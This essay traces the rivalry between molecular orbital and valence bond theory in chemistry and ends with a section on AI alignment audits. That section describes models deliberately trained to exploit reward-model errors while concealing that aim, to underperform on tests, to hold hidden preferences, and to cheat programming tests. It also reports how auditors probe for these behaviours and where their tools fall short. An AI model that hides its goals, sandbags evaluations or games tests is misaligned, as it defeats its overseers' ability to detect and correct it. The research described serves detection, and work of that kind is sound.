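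The best wave function in that space is the one with the lowest energy, and it is the same function whichever list a chemist uses to write it. McWeeny (1989), in *Valence bond theory. A tribute to the pioneers of 1927-1935*, concludes that the choice of approach makes no difference at this point.

The result holds only if both calculations start from the same orbitals, include every configuration and structure, and use the same energy operator, the part of Schrödinger's equation that represents the electrons' energy. The early rival treatments of benzene did not meet these conditions. Hückel's MO method had no explicit term for repulsion between electrons, while Pauling and Wheland kept only covalent structures and interactions between close neighbours. If two such calculations disagree, any of these simplifications could be responsible.

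A complete list of structures can be long, as it is for benzene, where six electrons share six orbitals, one on each carbon atom. For *N* electrons in *n* orbitals, the number of singlet structures is C(*n* + 1, *N*/2) × C(*n* + 1, *N*/2 + 1)/(*n* + 1), where C(*p*, *q*) is the number of ways to choose *q* things from *p*. This gives 3 × 3/3 = 3 for hydrogen (*ab* + *ba*, *aa* and *bb*) and 35 × 35/7 = 175 for benzene. *The valence-bond theory of molecular structure* also gives 175 singlet structures for benzene, along with 189 triplet structures.

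Of benzene's 175 structures, only the five that Pauling and Wheland mixed are covalent. These are the two usual drawings, called Kekulé structures, and three Dewar structures, each of which pairs two carbon atoms on opposite sides of the ring. The other 170 are ionic. With ordinary atomic orbitals, *Valence Bond Theory* attributes 68% of the complete wave function to the ionic structures and 22% to the two Kekulé structures together.

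Chemists have also confirmed the equivalence by calculation. *The valence-bond theory of molecular structure* used every VB structure for the four π electrons of cyclobutadiene, and its results agreed with those David Craig obtained from a complete set of MO configurations. Hiberty and Ohanessian expanded a benzene wave function from MO theory with configuration interaction into VB structures. *Valence Bond Theory* reports that the result was strictly identical to the wave function from a direct VB calculation.

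### Coulson and Fischer's function

In 1949 the British theoretical chemist Charles Coulson and his colleague Inga Fischer reached the complete hydrogen function with a single covalent structure. Fischer later took the name Fischer-Hjalmars, as *Many Electrons, One Determinant* (2026) explains, and it was she who presented Mulliken's Nobel Prize. She and Coulson kept Heitler and London's form but let each atomic orbital spread a little onto the other atom. If *p* = *a* + ε*b* and *q* = *b* + ε*a*, where ε measures the spread, then:

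*pq* + *qp* = (1 + ε²)(*ab* + *ba*) + 2ε(*aa* + *bb*)

This is Heitler and London's function when ε is 0, and it becomes the function of simple MO theory when ε is 1, because both orbitals are then *a* + *b*. Values in between give every mix from purely covalent to equal covalent and ionic shares. Weinbaum's ratio of 3.9 corresponds to an ε of about 0.13, so each orbital extends only slightly onto the neighbouring atom.

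The bond is entirely covalent when written with *p* and *q*, but the same bond has an ionic part when written with *a* and *b*. Shaik and Hiberty's *Valence Bond Theory, Its History, Fundamentals, and Applications* (2004) puts that part at about 25% for a typical bond between like atoms. McWeeny points out that if a chemist reshapes the atomic orbitals so that they no longer overlap, the covalent structure alone gives no bond, and the binding has to come through the ionic structures. The percentage of ionic character therefore depends on the choice of orbitals, and two chemists can disagree about it while using the same wave function.

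Theorists are still trying other choices. *Strictly localized orbitals from spatial partitioning with the discontinuous Galerkin method* (2026) confines each orbital to the region of space around one atom, so orbitals on different atoms cannot overlap, and still obtains a VB-type expansion.

A single structure with spread orbitals exactly matches the complete function only in simple cases such as hydrogen, but it can come close in larger molecules. William Goddard and others built the methods of modern VB theory on this idea. McWeeny describes a calculation on benzene that let the orbitals take whatever shape gave the lowest energy. Each orbital stayed mainly around one carbon atom, and the two Kekulé structures then gave almost the same result as all 175 structures. Pauling's drawings of benzene thus come much closer to the complete function with small tails on the orbitals than without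 them.

MO theory also has a term named after Coulson and Fischer. In one common MO method, the two electrons of a bond may occupy different orbitals. The best orbitals are identical up to a certain bond length, called the Coulson–Fischer point, and beyond it each shifts towards a different atom.

### Orbitals that cover the molecule and orbitals that follow the bonds

Even within simple MO theory, a chemist can replace orbitals that cover the whole molecule with orbitals that each follow one bond, without changing the wave function. For two electrons with parallel spins in the orbitals *f* and *g*, the wave function is *fg* − *gf*, because it must change sign when the electrons trade places. If the electrons are in (*f* + *g*)/√2 and (*f* − *g*)/√2 instead, multiplying out gives *gf* − *fg*, the same function with its sign reversed. The reversal has no physical effect, because probabilities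 depend on the square of the wave function.

Beryllium hydride, H–Be–H, has two filled bonding orbitals that each span the whole molecule. One has the same sign at both ends, and the other has opposite signs. Adding them produces an orbital that lies mostly along one Be–H bond, and subtracting them produces one that lies mostly along the other. The same is true for electrons of the opposite spin, so the result looks like two ordinary electron-pair bonds.

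Mathematicians call such a replacement a rotation, and infinitely many are possible. A common choice keeps the electron pairs as far apart as possible. For methane, CH₄, this choice gives four equivalent orbitals that point from the carbon to the hydrogens and contain Pauling's tetrahedral hybrids. *Valence Bond Theory* stresses that both sets of orbitals give the same electron density, energy and other molecular properties.

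Methane was nevertheless a standard argument against localised bonds. When light knocks electrons out of methane, the electrons' energies form two separate peaks, but four identical bonds seem to imply only one. Shaik and Hiberty answer that the missing electron could have come from any of the four bonds, so the ion's wave function must mix all four possibilities. If each has energy α, and each interacts with every other by the same amount β, the mixture produces one state with energy α + 3β and three with energy α − β, which gives two peaks. Starting from orbitals that spread over the whole molecule gives this result faster, because those orbitals already have two different energies.

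Localised orbitals resemble the bonds of VB theory, but each one still holds two electrons that move independently, as in simple MO theory, so each bond has too much ionic character. Removing the excess requires configuration interaction.

### What the theorem leaves unequal

Chemists seldom use complete lists of configurations or structures, so they usually compare versions of the theories that the theorem does not cover. Shaik and Hiberty show that the simplest versions already coincide when two atoms share one, three or four electrons, which is why Pauling's three-electron bonds match the MO account of oxygen. The simplest versions differ for the two-electron bond, which is by far the most common kind.

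The theories also differ in how much computation they require. Simple MO theory describes a molecule with all its electrons paired by a single determinant, a sum of products that changes sign when two electrons trade places. A VB function with *n* covalent bonds needs 2ⁿ determinants, or 16 for methane, and ionic structures add more. *Quantum Monte Carlo with Jastrow-valence-bond wave functions* (2011) uses one covalent and two ionic structures for each two-electron bond, so fluorine's single bond needs 3 structures and nitrogen's triple bond needs 3³ = 27. Oxygen, with one ordinary bond and two three-electron bonds, needs 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 structures.

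Overlap between orbitals adds to the work of a VB calculation. MO theorists use orbitals that have no net overlap, so most terms in the energy vanish. VB orbitals on neighbouring atoms do overlap, and McWeeny explains that the calculation must in one way or another deal with all *N*! ways of permuting *N* electrons, which is more than 3.6 million for ten electrons. He attributes the slow development of accurate VB methods purely to such technical difficulties.

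Computers have since reduced the problem but not removed it. XMVB's *What is Valence Bond (VB) Theory?*, an introductory lecture for users of a VB program, explains that modern VB methods save effort by letting the orbitals spread, but this makes the meaning of each structure less precise. It advises chemists to turn to VB theory only when their research closely concerns bonding and MO theory has not explained that bonding well.

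In the conversation that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2003, Hoffmann and Hiberty argued over how much the equivalence matters. Hoffmann accepted that the extended theories are the same for hydrogen, but said that "a tad beyond H2" they differ at their simplest level, which is the level practising chemists find useful. Hiberty replied that localising the orbitals of a larger molecule produces a picture very close to the VB one. He added that the equivalence continues at higher levels, where Coulson and Fischer's kind of function already includes much of the electron correlation that takes hundreds of configurations to capture in MO theory. Hoffmann called this "sophistry". In his view, each theory approaches the complete function by its own route, and which route is more helpful depends on the molecule.

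Hiberty is right that a chemist can always extend either theory until it gives the same answer as the other, but Hoffmann has the better case about the theories as chemists use them. Localising the orbitals changes the picture without turning the simple MO function into a VB one. And if one VB function can replace hundreds of MO configurations, a chemist with limited computing time has a good reason to prefer it, so the two theories are not equivalent in use.

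The calculations also support Hoffmann's view that the better route depends on the problem. *The valence-bond theory of molecular structure* reports that VB results for benzene with ordinary atomic orbitals converged only slowly as structures were added, whereas a few MO configurations apparently represent the ground state well. MO theory converges more slowly where bonds stretch or break. McWeeny cites work on water that used thousands of configurations, and the series of corrections had still not converged satisfactorily at the 48th order. Shaik and Hiberty report that eight VB structures are enough to accurately calculate the energy barrier for a hydrogen atom displacing another from a hydrogen molecule.

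## Why chemists changed theories after the equivalence had been stated

Slater pointed out in 1932 that the two methods converge, and Van Vleck and Albert Sherman did so again in 1935, in a long review of the quantum theory of valence. Shaik and Hiberty report that Van Vleck and Sherman thought it senseless to quibble about which method was better. Few chemists took notice. Most preferred VB theory for the next twenty years and then switched to MO theory, although the mathematics connecting the two had not changed.

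Slater continued to rank the methods. Berson (1996), in *Erich Hückel, Pioneer of Organic Quantum Chemistry*, quotes him at a 1934 physics conference as being in "entire agreement" with Hückel and Hund that MO theory was the better way to compute the forces between atoms. Although he had helped to found VB theory, he added that Pauling's calculations seemed to make "quite unwarranted use of the theory". This did not contradict what he had written in 1932, because in 1934 nobody could complete either method for any sizeable molecule. The equivalence did not help chemists choose between the unfinished versions they had to use.

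### Two changes of fortune

The historian Stephen Brush followed the rivalry through the case of benzene. In Part 1 of *Dynamics of theory change in chemistry* (1999), he finds that chemists generally accepted Pauling's theory by 1945. According to Part 2, many quantum chemists already thought MO theory gave better numbers, but it was harder to picture and fitted badly with traditional ideas about bonds. MO theory came to dominate theoretical discussion in the 1950s and 1960s, and other chemists began to accept it. Brush dates the end of the change to about 1980.

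Other accounts give different dates. Shaik told Hoffmann that MO theory was dominant by 1955, but in the history he wrote with Hiberty, chemists were only beginning to favor it then. The dates probably differ because chemists adopted MO theory at different times. In the conversation he published with colleagues, Hoffmann says that spectroscopists accepted it in the 1930s, followed by chemists working on the shapes of small molecules, and later by organic and inorganic chemists.

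VB theory began to regain support in the 1970s, when theorists developed better ways to calculate with it, and regained more in the 1980s, when they used it to explain how reactions happen.

The rivalry between molecular orbital and valence bond theory continued for at least two generations after their equivalence had been stated. This is little encouragement for AI safety researchers who hope that a proof of equivalence would end their own dispute.

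Most of the people who have explained why chemists changed theories took a side themselves. Shaik and Hiberty, on the VB side, acknowledge that parts of their history rest on their own opinions and on remarks by colleagues. Hoffmann is on the MO side, as are Brush and Berson. Brush studied under Coulson, one of the theory's best-known teachers, and Berson took his doctorate with William Doering, who did some of the experiments that helped MO theory win. The historians Kostas Gavroglu and Ana Simões instead describe German and American traditions that diverged and then came together, which puts the American rivals Pauling and Mulliken on the same side.

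### Pauling and the teachers of MO theory

Berson, who lived through the period when VB theory was dominant, remembers many American organic chemists as "uninformed and indifferent, if not hostile" towards MO theory. Most were content with Pauling's drawings, and few would have struggled through Hückel's papers, which were full of equations and, with one obscure exception, not available in English.

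Hoffmann adds that Pauling was the leading structural chemist in the United States. He guesses that Pauling and his students had determined half the crystal structures then known, so chemists trusted him as an experimenter as well as a theorist. In Hoffmann's view, VB theory took hold without making any risky predictions.

Pauling told his readers little about molecular orbital (MO) theory. In a chapter for a 1943 textbook of advanced organic chemistry, he mentioned Hückel's theory but declined to discuss it, on the grounds that resonance was "more closely related to the usual concepts of chemistry". His famous book, *The Nature of the Chemical Bond*, contained no MO diagrams, according to *Valence Bond Theory*.

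By the third edition of his book, in 1960, this had begun to damage Pauling. Shaik and Hiberty list omissions and mistakes, including a very awkward account of ferrocene, though MO theory explained ferrocene's bonding simply. Ferrocene has an iron atom between two rings of five carbons. The book also described the boron compound B₁₂H₁₂ as uncharged, leaving out its two extra electrons. When Hoffmann met Pauling at a job interview in 1962, Pauling was still arguing for the uncharged molecule, although MO theorists had correctly predicted the charged one and chemists had already made it.

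Hoffmann thinks valence bond theory lost its influence when Pauling turned to biology, because it had depended on his skill as an advocate. Shaik objects that the theory also made good chemical sense. They agree that Pauling stopped developing it once he was satisfied with it, and Shaik and Hiberty accept that by the 1950s it no longer led chemists to new experiments.

Meanwhile, MO theory acquired good teachers. Michael Dewar complained in his 1949 textbook that resonance theory was a game that "can be played happily by almost anyone", whether or not they understood the principles. Coulson told a Royal Society meeting in 1951 that VB theory had no good theoretical basis, only two years after he and Fischer had shown how to improve VB theory. His book *Valence* (1952) did for MO theory some of what Pauling's book had done for VB theory. When Mulliken won the Nobel Prize, the physicist John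 Platt wrote that simplified versions of MO theory had even reached high schools.

Good teaching helps explain why MO theory spread so fast, but its teachers also had better results to show than they would have had in the 1930s. The most important came from Hückel's work on rings.

### Hückel's rule and the molecules that tested it

Hückel treated benzene by both methods in an 84-page paper of 1931, and preferred the MO version. He considered a ring of *m* carbon atoms, each with one orbital available to the π electrons. The energies of the molecular orbitals are:

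*E* = α + 2β cos(2π*k*/*m*), with *k* = 0, ±1, ±2 and so on

Here α is the energy of an electron that stays on one carbon atom, and β, which is negative, again measures the gain from spreading to a neighbour. There is one lowest level, at *k* = 0. Above it the levels come in pairs, because *k* and −*k* give the same energy. Physically, the two orbitals of a pair correspond to an electron going round the ring clockwise and anticlockwise. (If *m* is even, there is also a single level at the top.)

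The lowest level holds two electrons and each pair of levels holds four, so the shells are full at 2, 6, 10 or, in general, 4*n* + 2 electrons, where *n* is zero or any positive whole number. Hückel compared these full shells to those of the noble gases, which hardly react. Benzene's six electrons have a total energy of 6α + 8β, while three separate double bonds would have 6α + 6β, so the ring is more stable by 2β.

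The rule covers charged rings as well, including several that nobody had made in 1931:

| Ring | π electrons | Outer shell | What chemists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclopropenyl cation, C₃H₃⁺ | 2 | full | a stable ion |
| Cyclobutadiene, C₄H₄ | 4 | half full | very hard to make, highly reactive |
| Cyclopentadienyl anion, C₅H₅⁻ | 6 | full | forms easily |
| Benzene, C₆H₆ | 6 | full | very stable |
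| Tropylium cation, C₇H₇⁺ | 6 | full | a stable ion |
| Cycloheptatrienyl anion, C₇H₇⁻ | 8 | half full | does not form easily |
| Cyclooctatetraene, C₈H₈ | 8 | half full | no special stability |

Resonance theory gave chemists no such guide. Cyclopentadiene is a much stronger acid than cycloheptatriene, as the rule implies, but counting resonance structures would suggest that cycloheptatriene is at least as strong. Each molecule can lose a hydrogen nucleus, leaving a negatively charged ring of five or seven carbons, and a chemist can draw five equivalent structures for the smaller ring and seven for the larger.

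Nobody deliberately tested the rule for about twenty years. During the 1940s Tetsuo Nozoe, a Japanese chemist working in Taiwan, studied a natural compound with a seven-membered ring that behaved surprisingly like benzene. He had read Pauling's book and could draw resonance structures for the compound, but they did not explain its behaviour. In 1951 two other groups published syntheses of tropone, a simpler relative. One of the papers, by Doering and Detert, cited Hückel and described stable rings as having 4*n* + 2 electrons. Berson believes nobody had stated the rule so briefly before. Nozoe had never heard of the rule, but he saw at once that it explained the compound's behaviour.

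The tropylium and cyclopropenyl ions followed, and Berson thinks they did most to persuade chemists that Hückel was right. He also writes that Hans Meerwein, the professor of organic chemistry at Marburg, tried around 1950 to interest a student in making the seven-membered ring with eight electrons. Meerwein apparently did not know that Hückel, who had predicted that ion's properties almost twenty years earlier, worked a few yards away in the physics department.

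Hückel's case fits the usual story of a decisive prediction much better than oxygen does. He worked out the properties of molecules that nobody had made, the rival theory as chemists then used it gave no guidance, and experiments later proved him right. The predictions could have counted in his theory's favor in the 1930s if more organic chemists had known about them. Berson suggests that Hückel might have won them over sooner with the slogan "4*n* + 2", or with the diagram that Arthur Frost and Boris Musulin published in the 1950s. To find the energy levels without algebra, the reader draws the ring inside a circle, with one corner pointing straight down, and reads the levels from the heights of the corners.

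The rule did not refute VB theory in general. Hiberty credits Fischer and Murrell with a simple VB derivation of it, published in 1963. By then organic chemists already knew the rule as an MO result.

### Cyclobutadiene

Cyclobutadiene was the most damaging case for VB theory. The calculation that went wrong is short. If the ring is square, there are two covalent structures, each with double bonds on one pair of opposite sides. Let *Q* be the part of the energy that does not depend on exchange, and *J* the negative energy that comes from neighbouring electrons trading places. Either structure alone has the energy *Q* + *J*. Berson sets out how Wheland mixed them. The overlap between the two structures is ½, and the energy *W* of the mixture satisfies:

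(*Q* + *J* − *W*)² = (½*Q* + 2*J* − ½*W*)²

The lower solution is *W* = *Q* + 2*J*, so resonance between the structures should stabilise cyclobutadiene by the size of *J*. The same method gives benzene an energy of *Q* + 2.61*J*, compared with *Q* + 1.5*J* for one Kekulé structure, a gain of 1.11 times the size of *J*. The gain per electron is 0.18 times the size of *J* for benzene and 0.25 times for cyclobutadiene, so cyclobutadiene should have been more stable for its size. In fact, benzene rings are common in nature, while cyclobutadiene is so reactive that chemists could make it only with great effort.

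Wheland knew the calculation was crude. He had ignored every exchange of electrons except those between neighbours, an assumption he called "extremely drastic", and he suspected that adding ionic structures would correct the result. Avital Shurki and her colleagues later showed that it does because certain ionic structures mix strongly with the covalent ones in benzene, while the symmetry of cyclobutadiene prevents this mixing. Berson attributes the error to leaving out exchanges in which electrons move round the whole ring together. The two explanations are probably related, since either correction lets electrons travel all the way round the ring, and whether there are four or six of them matters much only when they can do so.

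Simple Hückel theory correctly gave cyclobutadiene no special stability. The molecule's levels are α + 2β, α twice, and α − 2β, so four electrons have a total energy of 4α + 4β, the same as two separate double bonds. Wheland noticed that this success was partly an accident. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the carbon orbitals in order round the ring. The lowest molecular orbital is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and one of the two middle orbitals can be written as *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*. If each holds two electrons, adding and subtracting them gives *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* without changing the wave function. These are two separate double bonds, so Hückel's wave function describes only one of the two structures, and its energy had to equal that of two double bonds. The wave function also wrongly treats the sides of the square as unequal.

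In the early 1950s Craig found another problem. A calculation that includes the repulsion between electrons but keeps a single MO configuration predicts a triplet ground state for square cyclobutadiene. VB theory correctly predicts a singlet, even with covalent structures alone. MO theory needs configuration interaction to correct this error. Correcting VB theory's error about resonance energy requires including ionic structures or letting the orbitals spread onto neighbouring atoms. When William Goddard and Arthur Voter let the orbitals spread, their calculation gave cyclobutadiene less resonance energy than benzene, made it a singlet, and showed that the square tends to stretch into a rectangle.

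Before chemists made cyclobutadiene, MO theorists had predicted that it would be rectangular, because a square molecule would have two electrons for two orbitals of equal energy and could lower its energy by distorting. Early experiments pointed to a square, but the MO theorists were right to question those results.

Each simple theory therefore got something wrong about this molecule. Chemists in the 1930s and 1940s could see VB theory's mistake, because nobody had managed to make a compound that the theory predicted would be so stable. MO theory was wrong about the spin, which they could not check without a sample. This helps explain why they remembered cyclobutadiene only as a failure of VB theory.

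### The Woodward–Hoffmann rules

In 1965 Robert Woodward and Roald Hoffmann extended the same kind of electron counting from molecules to reactions. In a pericyclic reaction, bonds break and form together around a closed ring of atoms. The ring may exist only at the reaction's point of highest energy, but the number of electrons moving around it still matters.

In the Diels–Alder reaction, for example, butadiene contributes four electrons and ethylene two. These six electrons make the temporary ring resemble benzene, and the reaction goes easily. Two ethylenes reacting in the same way would contribute four electrons, and two butadienes would contribute eight. The rules forbid both reactions. A reaction whose electron count is a multiple of four can still happen if one part of the ring twists, so that the orbitals change sign once around the ring. The electron count therefore also predicts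 which of several three-dimensional shapes the product will have. In *Orbital Symmetry Control of Chemical Reactions*, Hoffmann and Woodward describe the principle as a tendency to maintain bonding throughout the reaction.

M. G. Evans had compared the Diels–Alder ring to benzene in 1939, but he did not find the rule. He thought the barrier would fall as more electrons could spread around the ring. As Berson shows, this reasoning would favour the joining of two butadienes, which the rule forbids.

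VB theorists derived the Woodward–Hoffmann rules soon afterwards. When Hiberty pointed this out, Hoffmann answered, "After we did it." Hoffmann thought the rules had succeeded because any intelligent graduate student could understand and apply them. Hiberty is right that the rules can be derived from either theory, but a chemist deciding what to learn in 1965 had good reason to choose the one that was producing new results, even if the other could reproduce them later.

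### Computers

Chemists became more interested in large molecules from the late 1940s, but VB calculations could not handle them. Chemists could study these molecules with semi-empirical MO methods, which take some of the difficult quantities from experiment. These methods could also calculate bond lengths and angles that VB calculations had to assume.

In the early 1970s John Pople and his colleagues developed GAUSSIAN 70, a program that calculated those quantities from scratch. It used MO theory, which is much easier to program because its orbitals have no net overlap. VB theory had no program as convenient. Density functional theory, which calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, later became popular in a form that also uses orbitals spread over the molecule.

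Shaik suggested to Hoffmann that computers alone may explain why chemists changed theories, because chemists are practical people who "simply went where they could calculate". Hoffmann agreed that they still do this, and was amazed at what became prominent merely because the program GAUSSIAN had a button for it.

Software helped MO theory succeed, but it was also partly a result of that success. Galbraith and colleagues argue that theorists put far more work into MO methods because chemists already believed VB theory was flawed. Better MO programs then gave the next generation another reason to ignore VB theory. But VB programs would have been harder to write anyway, because VB theory uses overlapping orbitals.

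### Which causes mattered most

Brush considered four reasons for the change: MO theory was more convenient for large molecules, its supporters explained it better to chemists, it had spectacular success with reactions, and it led to a general theory of which rings are stable. In 1996 he surveyed chemists by mail to explore how much each reason had mattered. Many of the events had happened thirty or forty years earlier, so the answers depended on old memories and on who could still reply.

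In *Making 20th Century Science*, which covers this case and many others, Brush finds that theories generally win acceptance by combining successful predictions with better explanations of old facts. Shaik cites Brush's work for the more sceptical conclusion that a theory can succeed without risky predictions. The rise of VB theory in the 1930s supports Shaik's conclusion. MO theory's later success fits Brush's better, although convenience and teaching also helped.

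The dates help to narrow down what began the change. Chemists were already moving towards MO theory in the mid-1950s, so later developments can only have strengthened that preference. These include the Woodward–Hoffmann rules, GAUSSIAN 70 and the experiments of the 1970s that measured the energies of electrons knocked out of molecules. *Pleading for a Dual Molecular-Orbital/Valence-Bond Culture* (Hiberty and Braïda, 2018) says that many researchers and teachers took those experiments as decisive proof of MO theory. Dewar's and Coulson's books, the tropone papers and the demand for calculations on larger molecules all came at about the right time to have begun the change. Pauling had neglected MO theory since the 1930s, but this did VB theory little harm until MO theory had more successes.

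### The return of VB theory

Hoffmann helped VB theory return. Shaik remembers him telling students over beer in the 1970s that the theory would come back. This shocked Shaik, who was then a keen student of MO theory. Hoffmann does not remember saying it. Shaik was later a junior researcher in Hoffmann's group, and Hoffmann let him work on VB theory there, though he had intended him to do something else.

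In 1981 Shaik published a VB model of why reactions have energy barriers. As the atoms move from reactants to products, the energy of the old bonding pattern rises and that of the new one falls. Mixing the patterns lowers the energy at the point where the two are equal, and the height that remains is the barrier. Shaik and Shurki (1999), in *Valence Bond Diagrams and Chemical Reactivity*, explain that the model drew on both theories. VB structures show which bonds change, and MO theory supplies the symmetry of the orbitals.

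VB calculations also improved. *Valence Bond Theory* reports that one VB program can now treat 26 electrons in 26 orbitals. For some difficult excited states of ethylene, ozone and sulphur dioxide, fewer than ten VB structures gave energies as accurate as standard MO calculations with tens of millions of configurations. A calculation with few structures can still be slow, however, because each structure may need its own set of orbitals. Hiberty and Braïda acknowledge that chemists still use MO theory far more often, mainly because it takes less computing time. Hoffmann liked the recent VB successes that Shaik and Hiberty listed for him, but called them "drops upon the ocean".

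VB theorists also disagree among themselves. Some keep each orbital on one atom, some let it spread a little, and others remove the overlap between orbitals. *Valence Bond Theory* complains that these groups behave like "segmented cults" that criticise or ignore one another, although they too are describing the same molecules in different ways. It contrasts them enviously with the MO theorists, whose methods Pople brought together.

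### The case for teaching both

Hiberty and Braïda want chemists to learn both theories and know when to use each. Their main example is water, whose oxygen atom has two pairs of electrons that take no part in its bonds. When light knocks an electron out of one of these pairs, experimenters measure two different energies. MO theory explains this most directly, with two different orbitals. In ice, however, each oxygen atom forms two equal hydrogen bonds with its neighbours, and two identical orbitals, pointing outwards like a rabbit's ears, explain this better. Adding and subtracting the orbitals in one set gives the other set, so it makes no sense to ask which is real.

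They also discuss propene, which has a methyl group next to a carbon–carbon double bond. The methyl group can rotate, and a chemist may want to know which position is most stable. The usual picture of one σ bond and one π bond does not make the answer obvious. If the chemist draws the double bond as two bent bonds, as Pauling did, they can easily see that the methyl hydrogens will sit in the gaps between the neighbouring bonds. Calculations put the alternative position about 2 kilocalories per mole higher in energy.

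Hoffmann came to a similar view by the end of his conversation with Shaik and Hiberty. He suggested an exercise from marriage counselling, in which each partner repeats what the other has said. Shaik and Hiberty praised MO theory for large molecules, for spectra and for predicting the shapes of reaction products. Hoffmann praised VB theory for showing how electrons move during a reaction and for its natural treatment of magnetism. He concluded that the theories were a "tool kit" and that a chemist with only one of them would be at a disadvantage. He still held that their simplest forms are different, but he was persuaded to keep both because each does some jobs better.

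Textbooks have been slower to change. Galbraith and colleagues found in 2021 that even books that introduce the two theories as equally useful go on to favour MO theory. One calls VB theory "a significant oversimplification", and several repeat the old mistake about oxygen. Some students who learn from these books become teachers and pass on the same judgement. Galbraith and colleagues ask textbook writers to stop presenting VB theory as a failure, so that students have a reason to learn it. They do not expect beginners to follow the mathematics of the equivalence.

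## Experiments that compare looking inside a model with testing its behaviour

Hückel's rule eventually gave MO theory a clear win over VB theory as chemists then used it, but AI safety has had no such result. Since 2025, researchers have run several direct contests between interpretability and behavioural evaluation, mostly as alignment audits, which search a model for hidden or unintended aims and behaviours. One group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who do not know what the flaw is try to find it. Some use only black-box tools, while others also get white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals. Each side has won at least one contest, and the outcome has depended heavily on how well the black-box investigators questioned the model.

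### A model with a hidden objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five too, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores in general. The researchers also trained it not to admit this goal.

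Four teams then investigated the model. To win, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the reward model's errors and list all 52. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the training data failed.

The best team used a sparse autoencoder and needed only one researcher for 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one that also responded to training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later checked whether the autoencoder had been necessary. An ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence found the documents equally well, so the result is not a clear win for interpretability.

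An investigator needs a model's weights to see its features, but can read its training documents without them. The winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that had taught the model about the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. The game therefore showed how useful training data can be, and reading training data is neither interpretability nor behavioural evaluation. It is hard to say how much the weights contributed, because every winning team also had the data.

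The autoencoder did beat the search at one task. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette and an investigator searches the training data for similar recipes, they find only more recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors. Anthropic's researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and said it did not yet know whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

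Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later experiment in which auditors had no access to the training data. The paper introduces a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The tool's training favours explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor using the tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without it, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

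This is the clearest result so far in favour of looking inside a model, since nobody could have reached the answer by searching documents. It is still modest, because the auditor failed about six times in seven and the experiment used a single artificial test model. The explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

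### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports a 2025 contest in which white-box tools did better than black-box ones, though neither did well. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One of the institute's teams trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried ten methods of identifying those that did.

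Reading transcripts and questioning the models largely failed. Linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations, showed more promise, but the first team later made them raise false alarms. Training the models further on correct answers was the most effective method. A single example from the test could restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But this training also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

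The most successful method falls between the two approaches. Testers must change the model's weights, but they judge the result by the model's test scores and need no theory of what goes on inside. The institute notes that outside testers often lack the access to do this, and that its models were only a stand-in for sandbagging that might arise on its own.

### AuditBench

The result of a contest that uses only one model, or five, may depend on the peculiarities of those models. To reduce this risk, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They started from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, to some models with example conversations and to others with invented documents describing it. They then trained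 the models not to confess, some with a weaker method and others with a stronger one. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every set-up, making 11,648 audits.

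With plain chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, at 58.0%, was a black-box tool that asks the target to continue raw text instead of answering as a chat assistant. Two other black-box tools came next, at 53.2% and 51.6%. All three use scaffolding, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than plain chat.

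White-box tools helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. Where the training against confessing was stronger, they lowered success by three to four points. One of them, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

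Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. On one type of target, the agent found the scepticism about regulation in 1 run out of 16 using plain chat, 8 using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it found it in 15 using either of two scaffolded black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped it find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. A scaffolded tool that had the target write the user's side of the conversation exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the target kept inventing users from Anthropic.

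A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. At other times it followed misleading output, as with the false confessions. It also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, the model under investigation cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles.

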